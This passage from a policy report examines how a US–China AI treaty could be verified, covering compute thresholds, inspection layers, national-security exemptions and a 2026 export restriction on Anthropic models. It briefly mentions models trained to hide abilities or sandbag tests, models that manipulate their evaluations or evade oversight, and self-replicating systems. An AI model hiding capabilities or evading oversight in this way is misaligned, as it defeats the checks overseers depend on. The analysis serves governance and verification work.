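The model covers a single decision, but states deal with each other repeatedly. If exposure would also end an agreement worth 5 to the state in the first example, L rises from 1 to 6 and the required chance of detection falls from 75% to 33%. The threat of losing the agreement only deters a government that values future cooperation. A government that expects a single breakthrough to settle the competition permanently has little to lose if the agreement ends.

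Fear of the other side's cheating works in the opposite direction. Let r be the chance that the rival is already cheating, and S the harm that a state avoids in that case by cheating too. The condition becomes

q ≥ (G + rS) / (G + L).

In the easier example, where G = 1 and L = 3, let S = 4. A state that fully trusts its rival complies if the chance of detection is at least 25%. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival is cheating, the required chance of detection rises to 75%. Once r exceeds 75%, even certain detection is not enough. Verification therefore has to reassure honest states as well as deter dishonest ones. Wagman (2026) similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She is a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School and a former official in the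 international effort against money laundering.

A government is also made up of many people, so it can break a treaty without anyone having decided to. A regulator under pressure from a ministry or a favoured company might accept an underreported training run or a suspiciously poor test result. Heavier penalties between states would do little to prevent this.

### What an outsider can observe

Anyone with an account can question a released model, so a foreign laboratory can check whether its outputs comply with a content rule without the developer's permission. If the developer has published the weights, the laboratory can also switch off the model's refusals and measure its capabilities thoroughly. If the developer only sells access, the laboratory sees what the model does with its safeguards on, which may be much less than it can do without them. Outsiders cannot measure the capabilities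 of an unreleased model unless they are given access to it.

| What the rule covers | What an outsider can check alone | What requires cooperation | A likely way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of a released model's answers | The answers | The system prompt and training | Give foreign users a different version |
| Capability of a released open-weight model | Nearly everything | Details of the training | Train the model to hide an ability |
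| Capability of a released closed model | Performance with safeguards on | Performance with safeguards off | Submit a weaker version for testing |
| Capability of an unreleased model | Almost nothing | Access to the model | Never declare the model |
| Training compute | Large sites and their power supply | What the chips calculated | Split the training among small sites |
| The developer's process | Published policies | Records, staff and premises | Run a second team in secret |

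Content rules are mostly easier to police than capability rules, but private models are a large exception. A state can use one to write propaganda and post it under human names, and outsiders who read the posts can't tell which model wrote them, or whether a model did. Whether content rules are harder to agree on depends on how specific they are. The Council of Europe's Convention attracted 20 states and the EU with general wording on equality, but an agreement that prescribed answers to political questions would probably attract very few.

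The hypothesis is less accurate for capability rules. The two governments name many of the same dangers but have not agreed on a single capability threshold. Compliance with these rules is hard to check mainly because they often have to cover models before release. Biased answers harm the people who receive them, so outsiders can usually see the evidence by the time the harm occurs. But a model that can break into networks may do damage while it is still in testing, as in the Hugging Face breach. A capability rule confined to released open-weight models would be about as easy to check as a content rule, but it would not cover the models that worry governments most.

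The compliance inequality makes this worse. A state gains little by secretly allowing a biased hiring model, so even a modest chance of detection may deter it. But it could gain a great deal from a secret model that finds flaws in a rival's power grid. Capability rules therefore tend to need the best detection where outsiders can see least, so drafters have good reason to look for something easier to observe.

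### Why drafters fall back on compute

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two further reasons to monitor compute: it can be measured, for example in operations per second, and only a few companies have enough of it. It also notes that some countries already restrict exports of the key hardware, which makes regulating compute contentious.

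*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Scher and co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divides training runs into three bands by compute. It prohibits runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Some well-known models already exceed the limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. The drafters set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they think setting it too high would do enormous harm.

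*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes many of its numbers as best guesses. It suggests that such details might belong outside the treaty, just as each country settles the specifics of nuclear inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its definitions close some obvious loopholes. *Article II* defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, which includes fine-tuning. The operation count is the higher of two totals, the operations as performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, so a developer can't lower it by using less precise arithmetic.

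The draft by Scher and co-authors also aims to slow hidden training by forbidding anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its rated speed. At half that speed, 16 chips perform about 7 × 10²⁰ operations a day, so they would reach the monitored threshold in about two weeks and the prohibited one in about four years. An amateur or a small company therefore has little chance of crossing the prohibited threshold in secret. A state might reach it in about three months by dividing the work among 16 such clusters, if linking them over a distance did not slow the training.

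More efficient training erodes all of these limits. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every h months, then after t months a run of C operations achieves what once took

E = C × 2^(t/h).

Suppose h, the time it takes for the computation needed to reach a given capability to halve, is eight months. After two years, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 8 × 10²⁴ operations today, more than were used to train either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B. After about four and a half years, a run too small to need any approval would produce a model as capable as one trained at today's prohibited limit. The parties could keep lowering the thresholds, but lower thresholds would cover more universities and ordinary companies, and the computers would be harder to find.

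The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, which is much harder to monitor than compute. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. He considers clusters that small effectively undetectable, and the draft would let people keep twice as many chips without monitoring. Later stages of research would be easier to detect. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so the people running a secret project would eventually want a bigger and more visible computer.

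Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support research restrictions, one of which uses capability tests. Inspectors could test a declared model to see whether it is better than its known training can explain. An unexplained jump wouldn't prove a violation, but it would help inspectors decide where to look. The test would only have to show that the developer's account of the model is incomplete, not that the model is dangerous.

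Another proposal would put the limit in the hardware. *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, in Nautilus, describes an October 2026 plan under which factories would, for perhaps ten years, stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can run existing models but can't practically train new ones. Inspectors could then concentrate on a handful of factories and count fewer training runs. But they would still have to find and watch the world's large existing stock of chips that can train models.

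### Rules about the developer's process

A treaty could regulate how developers work instead of limiting what they build. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that the process of developing and deploying frontier AI can be constrained in ways that others can verify, report on and independently audit.

A process clause might require a developer to isolate every test environment from the internet, run a named set of tests before deployment, and keep a complete log of each training run. Two governments could disagree about whether a score of 62.7% or 99.9% reflects a model's true ability and still agree that the developer ran both tests. The duty to isolate test environments would also apply from the first day of testing. This avoids the circularity in the Hugging Face case, where a capability threshold would have imposed security duties only after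 a dangerous test.

Some of the necessary methods have precedents. Scher suggests stationing auditors inside AI companies, much as the United States has kept full-time resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. He also suggests that developers register plans for sensitive research before starting it, and that an AI system screen their code and tell inspectors only whether it found something relevant to the treaty. Another idea is that at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that no prohibited work is under way, so that a false statement would require more people to lie.

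Process rules are effective only at the sites they cover, and an auditor at OpenAI or DeepSeek learns nothing about a secret military laboratory. These rules are easier for a competitive government to accept than a cap because its companies can keep advancing, but for the same reason the rules would do less to reassure a rival that fears being overtaken.

### Six layers of verification and their readiness

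*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a review from Oxford, made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics and still found that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances. Existing hardware would be enough for some of these agreements, but others would need major investment in new infrastructure.

In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors have to check both that the computing a state declares is what the state says it is and that the state has no large undeclared computing. The paper concerns thousands of chips running for several months, so it doesn't offer a way to find the small clusters that worry Scher. It describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own.

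| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on chips | The chip logs traces of its own activity | Unsolved technical problems; suppliers that a rival may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips | Technical and security problems; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power meters and similar devices show whether declared work accounts for all the activity | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted computers |
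| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted communications and hacking | Adversarial, and hard to prove to others |

The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Most of that work remained to be done in 2026, when the Institute for Progress recommended building a fully verifiable data centre and creating new government research programmes on verification.

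Several weak layers can add up to a strong system. If k independent layers each have a chance d of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one does is

q = 1 − (1 − d)^k.

If each layer has an invented 20% chance of detecting a violation, the three layers based on people have a combined chance of about 49%, and all six have about 74%. A 49% chance is comfortably enough to deter a state with G = 1 and L = 3, but 74% falls just short of the 75% needed when G = 3 and L = 1. The layers may not be independent in practice, since one capable security service could screen the staff, guard the site and tamper with the devices.

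Whistleblower rewards and inspections have encouraging precedents, though neither precedent involved a secret national project of this importance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests also offering asylum to informants and their families, which would matter more to an engineer in a secret state laboratory than to someone reporting financial fraud. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, parties can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in any member state, and the host has no right to refuse. No party has ever used this power, so nobody knows how a government would respond.

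A more radical way to simplify verification is to let a single international body run all frontier development. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* notes that such a monopoly would require less invasive monitoring, though it might reduce national sovereignty. Inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether a large training run broke the rules, because any large run outside the joint project would be a violation. According to the paper, it is too soon to tell whether this is more feasible than the alternatives.

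### Three inspections or seven

Governments have disagreed before about the number of inspections. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some of the sites. Each visit would have given them some assurance and an opportunity to spy. An article in War on the Rocks, a publication on military strategy, uses this dispute as a warning for AI.

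The compliance inequality can help explain why a difference of four inspections seemed worth arguing over. Suppose that a state hides one test among 20 ambiguous tremors in a year, and that inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections have a 15% chance of finding the test, and seven have a 35% chance. If the state complies only if its risk of being caught is at least 25%, seven inspections deter it but three don't. Nobody could have calculated the real requirement this precisely, and according to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which needed the most intrusive checks.

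AI has a similar problem because one cluster of chips may serve a chatbot, a university and an intelligence agency. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor may want to know how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are calculating. The same information could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. War on the Rocks cites research on other technologies that are easier and harder to monitor. Satellites can count missile silos because they are easy to recognise and have no other use. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

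War on the Rocks argues that monitoring should be filterable, meaning that the equipment should separate the answer to the treaty question from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what information left the site. For a compute limit, the output might be a single yes or no. But a long series of such answers could reveal how often a laboratory starts a new experiment, especially when an analyst compares them with power use, satellite pictures and job advertisements. Better AI makes those inferences easier, so a disclosure that seems harmless today could become revealing later. This concern is an honest reason for a government to resist monitoring, but a government that intends to cheat can also cite it. Secrecy can also be a legal ground for refusing inspectors.

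### The leader and the laggard

China has an objection to capability caps that better inspections wouldn't resolve. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't agree to a deal on the pace of AI that puts it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

A cap that covers existing models closes the gap between the leader and the laggard, because the leader has to withdraw its best models while the laggard continues up to the limit. The leader keeps its advantage if the cap covers only new training. The draft by Scher and co-authors is closer to this second kind, since it would stop new training above 10²⁴ FLOP but let companies go on serving existing models. An American company could then keep selling a system that no Chinese company could legally train. The draft still lists giving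 up the American technological lead among the disadvantages. The leader would be giving up the chance to extend its lead and the laggard the chance to catch up, so each could sincerely believe it was making the larger sacrifice.

Threats alone could get a resentful state to sign without changing what it would gain by cheating afterwards. Offering the laggard something it would risk losing through a violation would probably help more. The same draft mentions security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Losing these would add to L, and having them might reduce the advantage of a secret programme.

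The country in the lead may also object. War on the Rocks considers a weaker agreement, in which the United States and China would only declare large training runs in advance and accept monitoring of them. This agreement makes sense if both countries expect development to continue and neither expects a small lead to last. A country that expects its lead to become permanent would gain nothing by warning its rival.

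American accusations of distillation in September 2026 added another dispute. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better one, which lets a developer reproduce some of the better model's ability without repeating all of the work. This weakens a compute threshold because the new model's total excludes the computation used to build the better model. Distillation is also difficult to prove from outside, since a request sent to collect training data can look exactly like an ordinary customer's.

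ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American developers closely. Distillation accounts for only part of this difference of about seven months, because Chinese companies can also adopt efficiency gains that American ones have already proven, read published research, buy similar training data, or benefit from spying and smuggled chips.

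If that estimate is roughly right, an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could restrict its own companies without losing its lead as quickly as many people expect. This reduces S in the second inequality, the harm to an honest leader when a rival cheats, and so makes restraint less risky. But it offers China nothing, and Chinese negotiators could easily see longer release delays as a way to hold their country back.

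### States outside the agreement and open models

An agreement between the United States and China would leave other countries free to continue developing AI. Scher and co-authors estimate in their draft that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The draft relies first on incentives and pressure to bring other states in, then on sanctions and export controls, and as a last resort on disrupting dangerous projects.

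A treaty doesn't normally bind a state that hasn't accepted it, so the last of these measures could cause the kind of conflict arms control is meant to prevent. Export controls seem more practical while so few companies can make advanced chips. They would also be better at enforcing a compute limit than a content rule, because a country needs no scarce equipment to run a propaganda model that someone else has trained.

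A non-party can skip training by downloading an open-weight model, removing its refusals and running it on a computer too small for anyone to notice. Nobody can recall published weights, so an agreement that covers these models has to apply before release. A content rule constrains them even less, since anyone can retrain a politically neutral model to take one side.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht thinks this will lead to domestic political conflict before any treaty is ready. People who worry about security find it intolerable that everyone could have such powerful systems, and many others are nearly as appalled that governments would try to control them. A rule against releasing weights would also affect China more than the United States. It would interfere with the business strategy of Chinese companies, which publish many of the best open models, but leave the American practice of selling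 access mostly unaffected.

### Leaving the agreement

A state that no longer wants to comply can also withdraw lawfully. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found that the provisions for ending earlier weapons and environmental treaties mainly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. None of these treaties specifies conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose.

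The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the former Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let a party withdraw if it explains which extraordinary events made it do so. Such a clause reassures governments that they can respond if circumstances change, but others may not accept the explanation. The United Nations doesn't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate. If a treaty says nothing about withdrawal, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties still lets a party leave if the members intended to allow it or if the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, though only under strict conditions. Finke thinks a plausible example is a non-member gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

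He recommends four months' notice because the quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members that saw such a challenger building one could leave in time to stay ahead. That is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. A notice period also gives the members who stay time to react before the departing state resumes training. These two purposes conflict, because members that fear an outsider want a shorter notice period than members that fear each other.

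Finke suggests that the restrictions last for a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when developers could safely resume. Governments might accept this more readily than an open-ended limit. But companies that expect the restrictions to end could spend the period preparing to advance as fast as possible afterwards, and they could lobby against renewal as the end date approached.

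The consequences of withdrawal also depend on the kind of criterion. A state that leaves a treaty on bias gains no sudden military advantage, and its former partners can keep testing its released models. If it leaves a capability treaty, however, it may stop inspections just as its unreleased models are about to become dangerous. Its former partners would then have to rely on satellites, intelligence and the visible growth of its data centres.

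### A pact without trust

Wagman thinks an agreement is possible even if the United States and China never trust each other. The two governments won't agree soon on privacy, censorship or the values that AI should serve, but neither benefits from losing control of a system that can replicate itself, evade oversight or help cause a biological catastrophe. She proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs and on which development steps to slow or stop when those signs appear. Since perfect verification is impossible, she aims to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" (q and L in the inequality).

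Interviews by Gladstone AI, an American company that works on AI and national security, cast doubt on a treaty. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, also sees very little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI. Both countries seem to believe that they must outpace the other to dominate militarily and economically. Trager proposes an international standards body modelled on the boards that govern global finance.

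Finance offers some support for Wagman's approach. The Financial Action Task Force, where she chaired the group on risk, sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. It can't fine anyone, but banks treat listed countries with more suspicion, and many governments change their laws to get off the list. A similar body for AI could probably pressure a medium-sized country that wanted foreign chips and customers. It would have less effect on the United States or China, which can do more without other countries' approval.

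The disagreement depends heavily on what governments think they would gain by being first. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. That is plausible if a secret project is likely to produce a system that its own makers can't control, because the violator would share the danger and G would be small. If a government instead believes that it can control the system and that the winner will dominate for decades, G might be nine times L, and the government would comply only if the chance of detection were at least 90%. No method available now is likely to give that high a chance of catching a determined state.

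Wagman's warning signs also need more access than her title suggests. Outsiders can partly see one of them, an unusual increase in computing. But only someone inside the company can reliably observe the others, which include how much research AI does on its own, whether models try to manipulate their evaluations, and whether people can still see what increasingly autonomous systems are doing. Wagman recognises that independent evaluators inside companies solve the problem within the laboratory but not between rival states. China would want some assurance that evaluators in San Francisco weren't protecting an American company, and the United States would want the same assurance about evaluators in Hangzhou.

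## National-security claims and exemptions

Evaluators need a government's permission to test its unreleased models, and the government can refuse by citing national security. It could be making any of three claims. Suppose an intelligence agency has a model that can break into company networks on its own, which puts it over a treaty's threshold. The government could say that it needs the capability, perhaps to spy on a hostile army. It could say that a test would reveal secrets, such as which software flaws the agency knows about. Or it could say that the treaty doesn't cover the model because the model is military.

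A government can use national security to avoid a threshold's requirements in three ways. It can claim need, admitting that a model exceeds the threshold but rejecting the duty that follows. It can claim secrecy, so that the other parties cannot check whether it is doing its duty and have to take its word. An exemption for military systems goes furthest, because nobody has to measure the model at all.

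The claims also need different remedies. Better inspection methods may satisfy a government whose real concern is protecting secrets, but they would not satisfy one that wants to keep the capability. A government of the second kind might accept a duty to guard the model instead of giving it up. Drafters set the limits of the military claim when they define the treaty's scope.

### What existing exemptions leave out

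Article 3 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI contains three exclusions. The EU's AI Act has a narrower one in Article 2(3).

| Clause | What it leaves out | Limit on the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Convention, Article 3(2) | Activities "related to the protection of its national security interests" | They must respect international law and democratic processes |
| Convention, Article 3(3) | Research and development on systems not yet available for use | Tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law stay in |
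| Convention, Article 3(4) | Matters relating to national defence | None |
| AI Act, Article 2(3) | Systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes | Systems that also have a civilian purpose stay in |

Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI says only that a party "shall not be required" to apply the Convention to national-security activities, and the party's other human rights obligations continue. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption", which is slightly too strong. However, the clause doesn't specify who judges whether an activity really concerns national security, and a party that relies on it doesn't have to tell the others. Opinio Juris adds that, according to the treaty's explanatory report, the exemption applies to any type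 of entity, so it could cover a private company working for an intelligence agency.

The defence exclusion is more absolute. The European Commission (2025) traces it to the Statute of the Council of Europe, which has kept national defence out of the organisation's work since 1949. The exclusion therefore has little to do with AI, and negotiators in another forum wouldn't have to copy it.

The research exclusion could weaken a capability-based criterion as much as the other two exclusions, because a developer's most capable model is often unreleased and Article 3(3) leaves most work on unreleased models outside the treaty. The exception for harmful tests might have brought the Hugging Face breach under the treaty, if someone could show that the agents' intrusion threatened people's privacy. The exception would have applied because of how the test was run, regardless of the model's capabilities.

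The word "exclusively" makes the AI Act's exclusion much harder to apply broadly. According to an EU document published by EU Monitor, the exclusion covers systems used exclusively for national security, whoever carries out the activity. A company that sells the same model to an army and to the public can't use the army's contract to exempt the public product. Under the Convention's wording, a government could at least argue that the model's whole development was "related to" national security.

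The EU document also notes that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. So although the EU has ratified the Convention, it couldn't promise on its own that French or German intelligence agencies would submit their models for testing. A treaty covering those agencies would also need their governments' signatures.

### A classified threshold

The United States has gone further than an exemption by creating a secret threshold. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA),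 which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials.

The consequences are mild. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help the government choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence for new models. Agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not provide for sharing the threshold or the results with another government.

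In August, officials told a few technology companies that they would not publish the framework that puts the order into effect, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. ABC Color's *La Casa Blanca planea mantener en secreto su marco sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026), citing Axios, notes that American allies outside the process won't know how it works. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still confidential in September, and that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results or say who had taken part. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that it had submitted Astra.

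The secrecy has a legitimate purpose, because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to fail them, and the questions might reveal which attacks the NSA considers most advanced. But the government also has an interest in the capability it is measuring. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats advanced AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Semafor's opinion column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the real use of the reviews is to give the government a head start, which could help its own cyber operations.

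The NSA's double role weakens the process even for Americans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The civilian alternative, the Commerce Department's small AI testing centre, has stopped publishing its research and has been asked to report informally to the White House, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

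### Could a partner accept a threshold it can't see?

Suppose the United States tells China that a new American model is below a secret threshold. Let π be the chance, in China's view, that the model is really over the line China cares about, and m the chance that American officials would report such a model as "below", whether through error, dishonesty or a higher line. If they always report weaker models correctly, China's confidence that the model is below its own line should become

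(1 − π) / ((1 − π) + πm).

Suppose π, China's initial confidence that an American model is not dangerous, is 50%, and American officials report that the model is below the threshold. If China has seen the test and thinks it misses only one dangerous model in ten, the report raises its confidence to about 91%. If the threshold is secret and China thinks six in ten dangerous models would be reported as "below", the report raises its confidence to only about 63%, even if the officials are completely honest.

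A country's report that a model is over a secret threshold is more believable than a report that it is under, since being over usually brings duties or suspicion on the reporting country. Governments could therefore use a secret threshold to warn each other, but it couldn't do much to reassure them. Close allies that already share intelligence might accept one anyway, but China and the United States would have little reason to accept each other's.

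A threshold can be public even if the test for it is secret. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the American government has for decades published the limits in its export rules, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Some of these limits are international. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, publish a common list with technical thresholds. Members include Russia and the United States but not China.

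A cyber threshold could follow the same pattern. The parties could publish the rule that a model is covered if it exploits 20 of 100 planted flaws, but keep the flaws secret. Encryption is only a partial parallel, because anyone can read a key length in a product's specification, whereas "20 of 100" means little if the flaws are extremely hard to exploit. Each government could address this by sealing a copy of its test with a neutral body and opening it a year later, after replacing the test with a new one. Its partners would learn only then whether the old test had been reasonable, but a government that expects an audit has less freedom to rig its test.

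### The June restriction on Anthropic's models

Ten days after signing the order with its voluntary framework, the Trump administration used a compulsory power. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 without a licence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

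Lutnick's letter gave no reason why the restriction was necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which relies on a copy seen by Bloomberg. It did cite legal authority. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), identify two grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
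- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China or Russia.

It is doubtful that these powers extend that far. The lawyers note that the department had long advised companies that remote access to software was not an export if no code or technology changed hands. They also note that a bill in Congress would grant the authority the letter seemed to rely on. The rule on military intelligence covers particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

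The facts behind it are also disputed. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon had told the government about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that most public information came from people with an interest in the matter. He also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

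On 26 June, Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the company agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for future models. The restriction therefore ended through negotiation, without a published test result showing that the models were below any threshold.

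The U.S. government used this security claim to impose a restriction rather than avoid one. One problem this would cause for a treaty is unequal treatment. If Anthropic was right that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same things, the government restricted one model and left an equally capable one alone. Other countries would struggle to tell from this what the United States considers dangerous. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

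Export controls can also shut out inspectors. Read literally, the letter required Britain's AISI to get a licence before testing either model, although Anthropic says AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A joint laboratory with Chinese staff would have lost access just when American officials thought a model most dangerous. An agreement would therefore need each party to promise in advance to exempt treaty inspectors from its export controls, and to write that exemption into its own law.

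### Which capabilities security services want

The capabilities that look best suited to thresholds can do serious harm across borders, which is often why security services value them. This is a problem for capability-based criteria, though it is more serious for some than for others.

The problem of national-security exemptions is most serious for exploit discovery. Intelligence agencies use undisclosed software flaws to enter foreign networks, and a flaw loses most of its value once the software's maker repairs it. An agency therefore has some justification for claiming that it needs this capability and must keep it secret. The case for secrecy is weaker if testers use planted flaws, because the results show how good the model is without revealing which flaws the agency has collected. A government may still not want a rival to know how good its model is.

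A lack of rules can also harm agencies. In 2017, hackers published EternalBlue, an attack tool widely attributed to the NSA. Weeks later, the WannaCry attack used it and disrupted hospitals across England. A duty to guard powerful cyber models against theft would serve an agency's interests while letting it keep the capability.

Replication is different because an intelligence agency wants a tool it can stop. Stuxnet, a self-copying program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and then spread to computers around the world. Its makers had given it an expiry date in June 2012. A model that keeps its copies running without human help has no such limit and could attack the country that released it. Governments would give up little by forbidding replication that nobody can switch off. They would be more reluctant to accept limits on the individual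 steps of replication, such as renting servers under a false identity, which intelligence agencies do routinely.

For biological uplift, the only need a government can openly claim is for defensive research, which mostly concerns models that help experts. The government has a stronger case for secrecy, since a good test of expert uplift might contain information that would help someone build a weapon. But that is a reason to restrict who sees the test, and both governments could agree to that restriction.

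The objection is therefore strongest against a cap on exploit discovery and fairly weak against limits on uncontrolled replication and on help for novices. A treaty could restrict the last two and require only notification and secure storage for exploit discovery.

### Propaganda as a security matter

Content-based criteria may also prompt national-security claims. A biased chatbot is not a weapon, but governments have often treated information as a security matter. China's National Security Law of 2015 includes control of ideology among the state's tasks. In 2022 the EU banned the Russian broadcasters RT and Sputnik, calling their propaganda a threat to its public order and security. The United States passed a law in 2024 to force the sale of TikTok, partly because officials feared that China could covertly change what Americans saw on the app.

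Existing texts also contain national-security exemptions. The Council of Europe's Convention relies on content-based criteria, and its exemption applies to them. The American procurement rules on neutral models exempt national security systems.

A truthfulness test would soon include a question that one government considers vital to its security. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he asked for cooperation on AI safety and urged the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). If a treaty's question bank included the question of whether Taiwan is a country, China would probably treat the answer key as an attack on its sovereignty.

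The secrecy claim is weak for released models, which foreign laboratories can query freely, but the other two claims are as strong as they are for cyber tools. A government can say that it needs persuasive models to answer an enemy's propaganda, or that the unit using them belongs to the army. These claims would also be harder to negotiate around. Two governments can both want to stop a self-copying program that nobody controls, but each may regard its own propaganda as a defence against the other's.

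### Protecting secrets during an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent for handling secrecy claims. A state that receives a short-notice inspection can use "managed access", which lets it remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to whether particular chemicals are present. It can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In exchange, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it hides is unrelated to chemical weapons.

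An AI agreement might let inspectors run agreed tests through a screen in a closed room, without access to the weights. They could choose three models at random from a sealed list of 20 and take away only a yes or no for each. The parties would have to agree on the threshold beforehand, so each result would be much more informative than a yes or no from a secret test.

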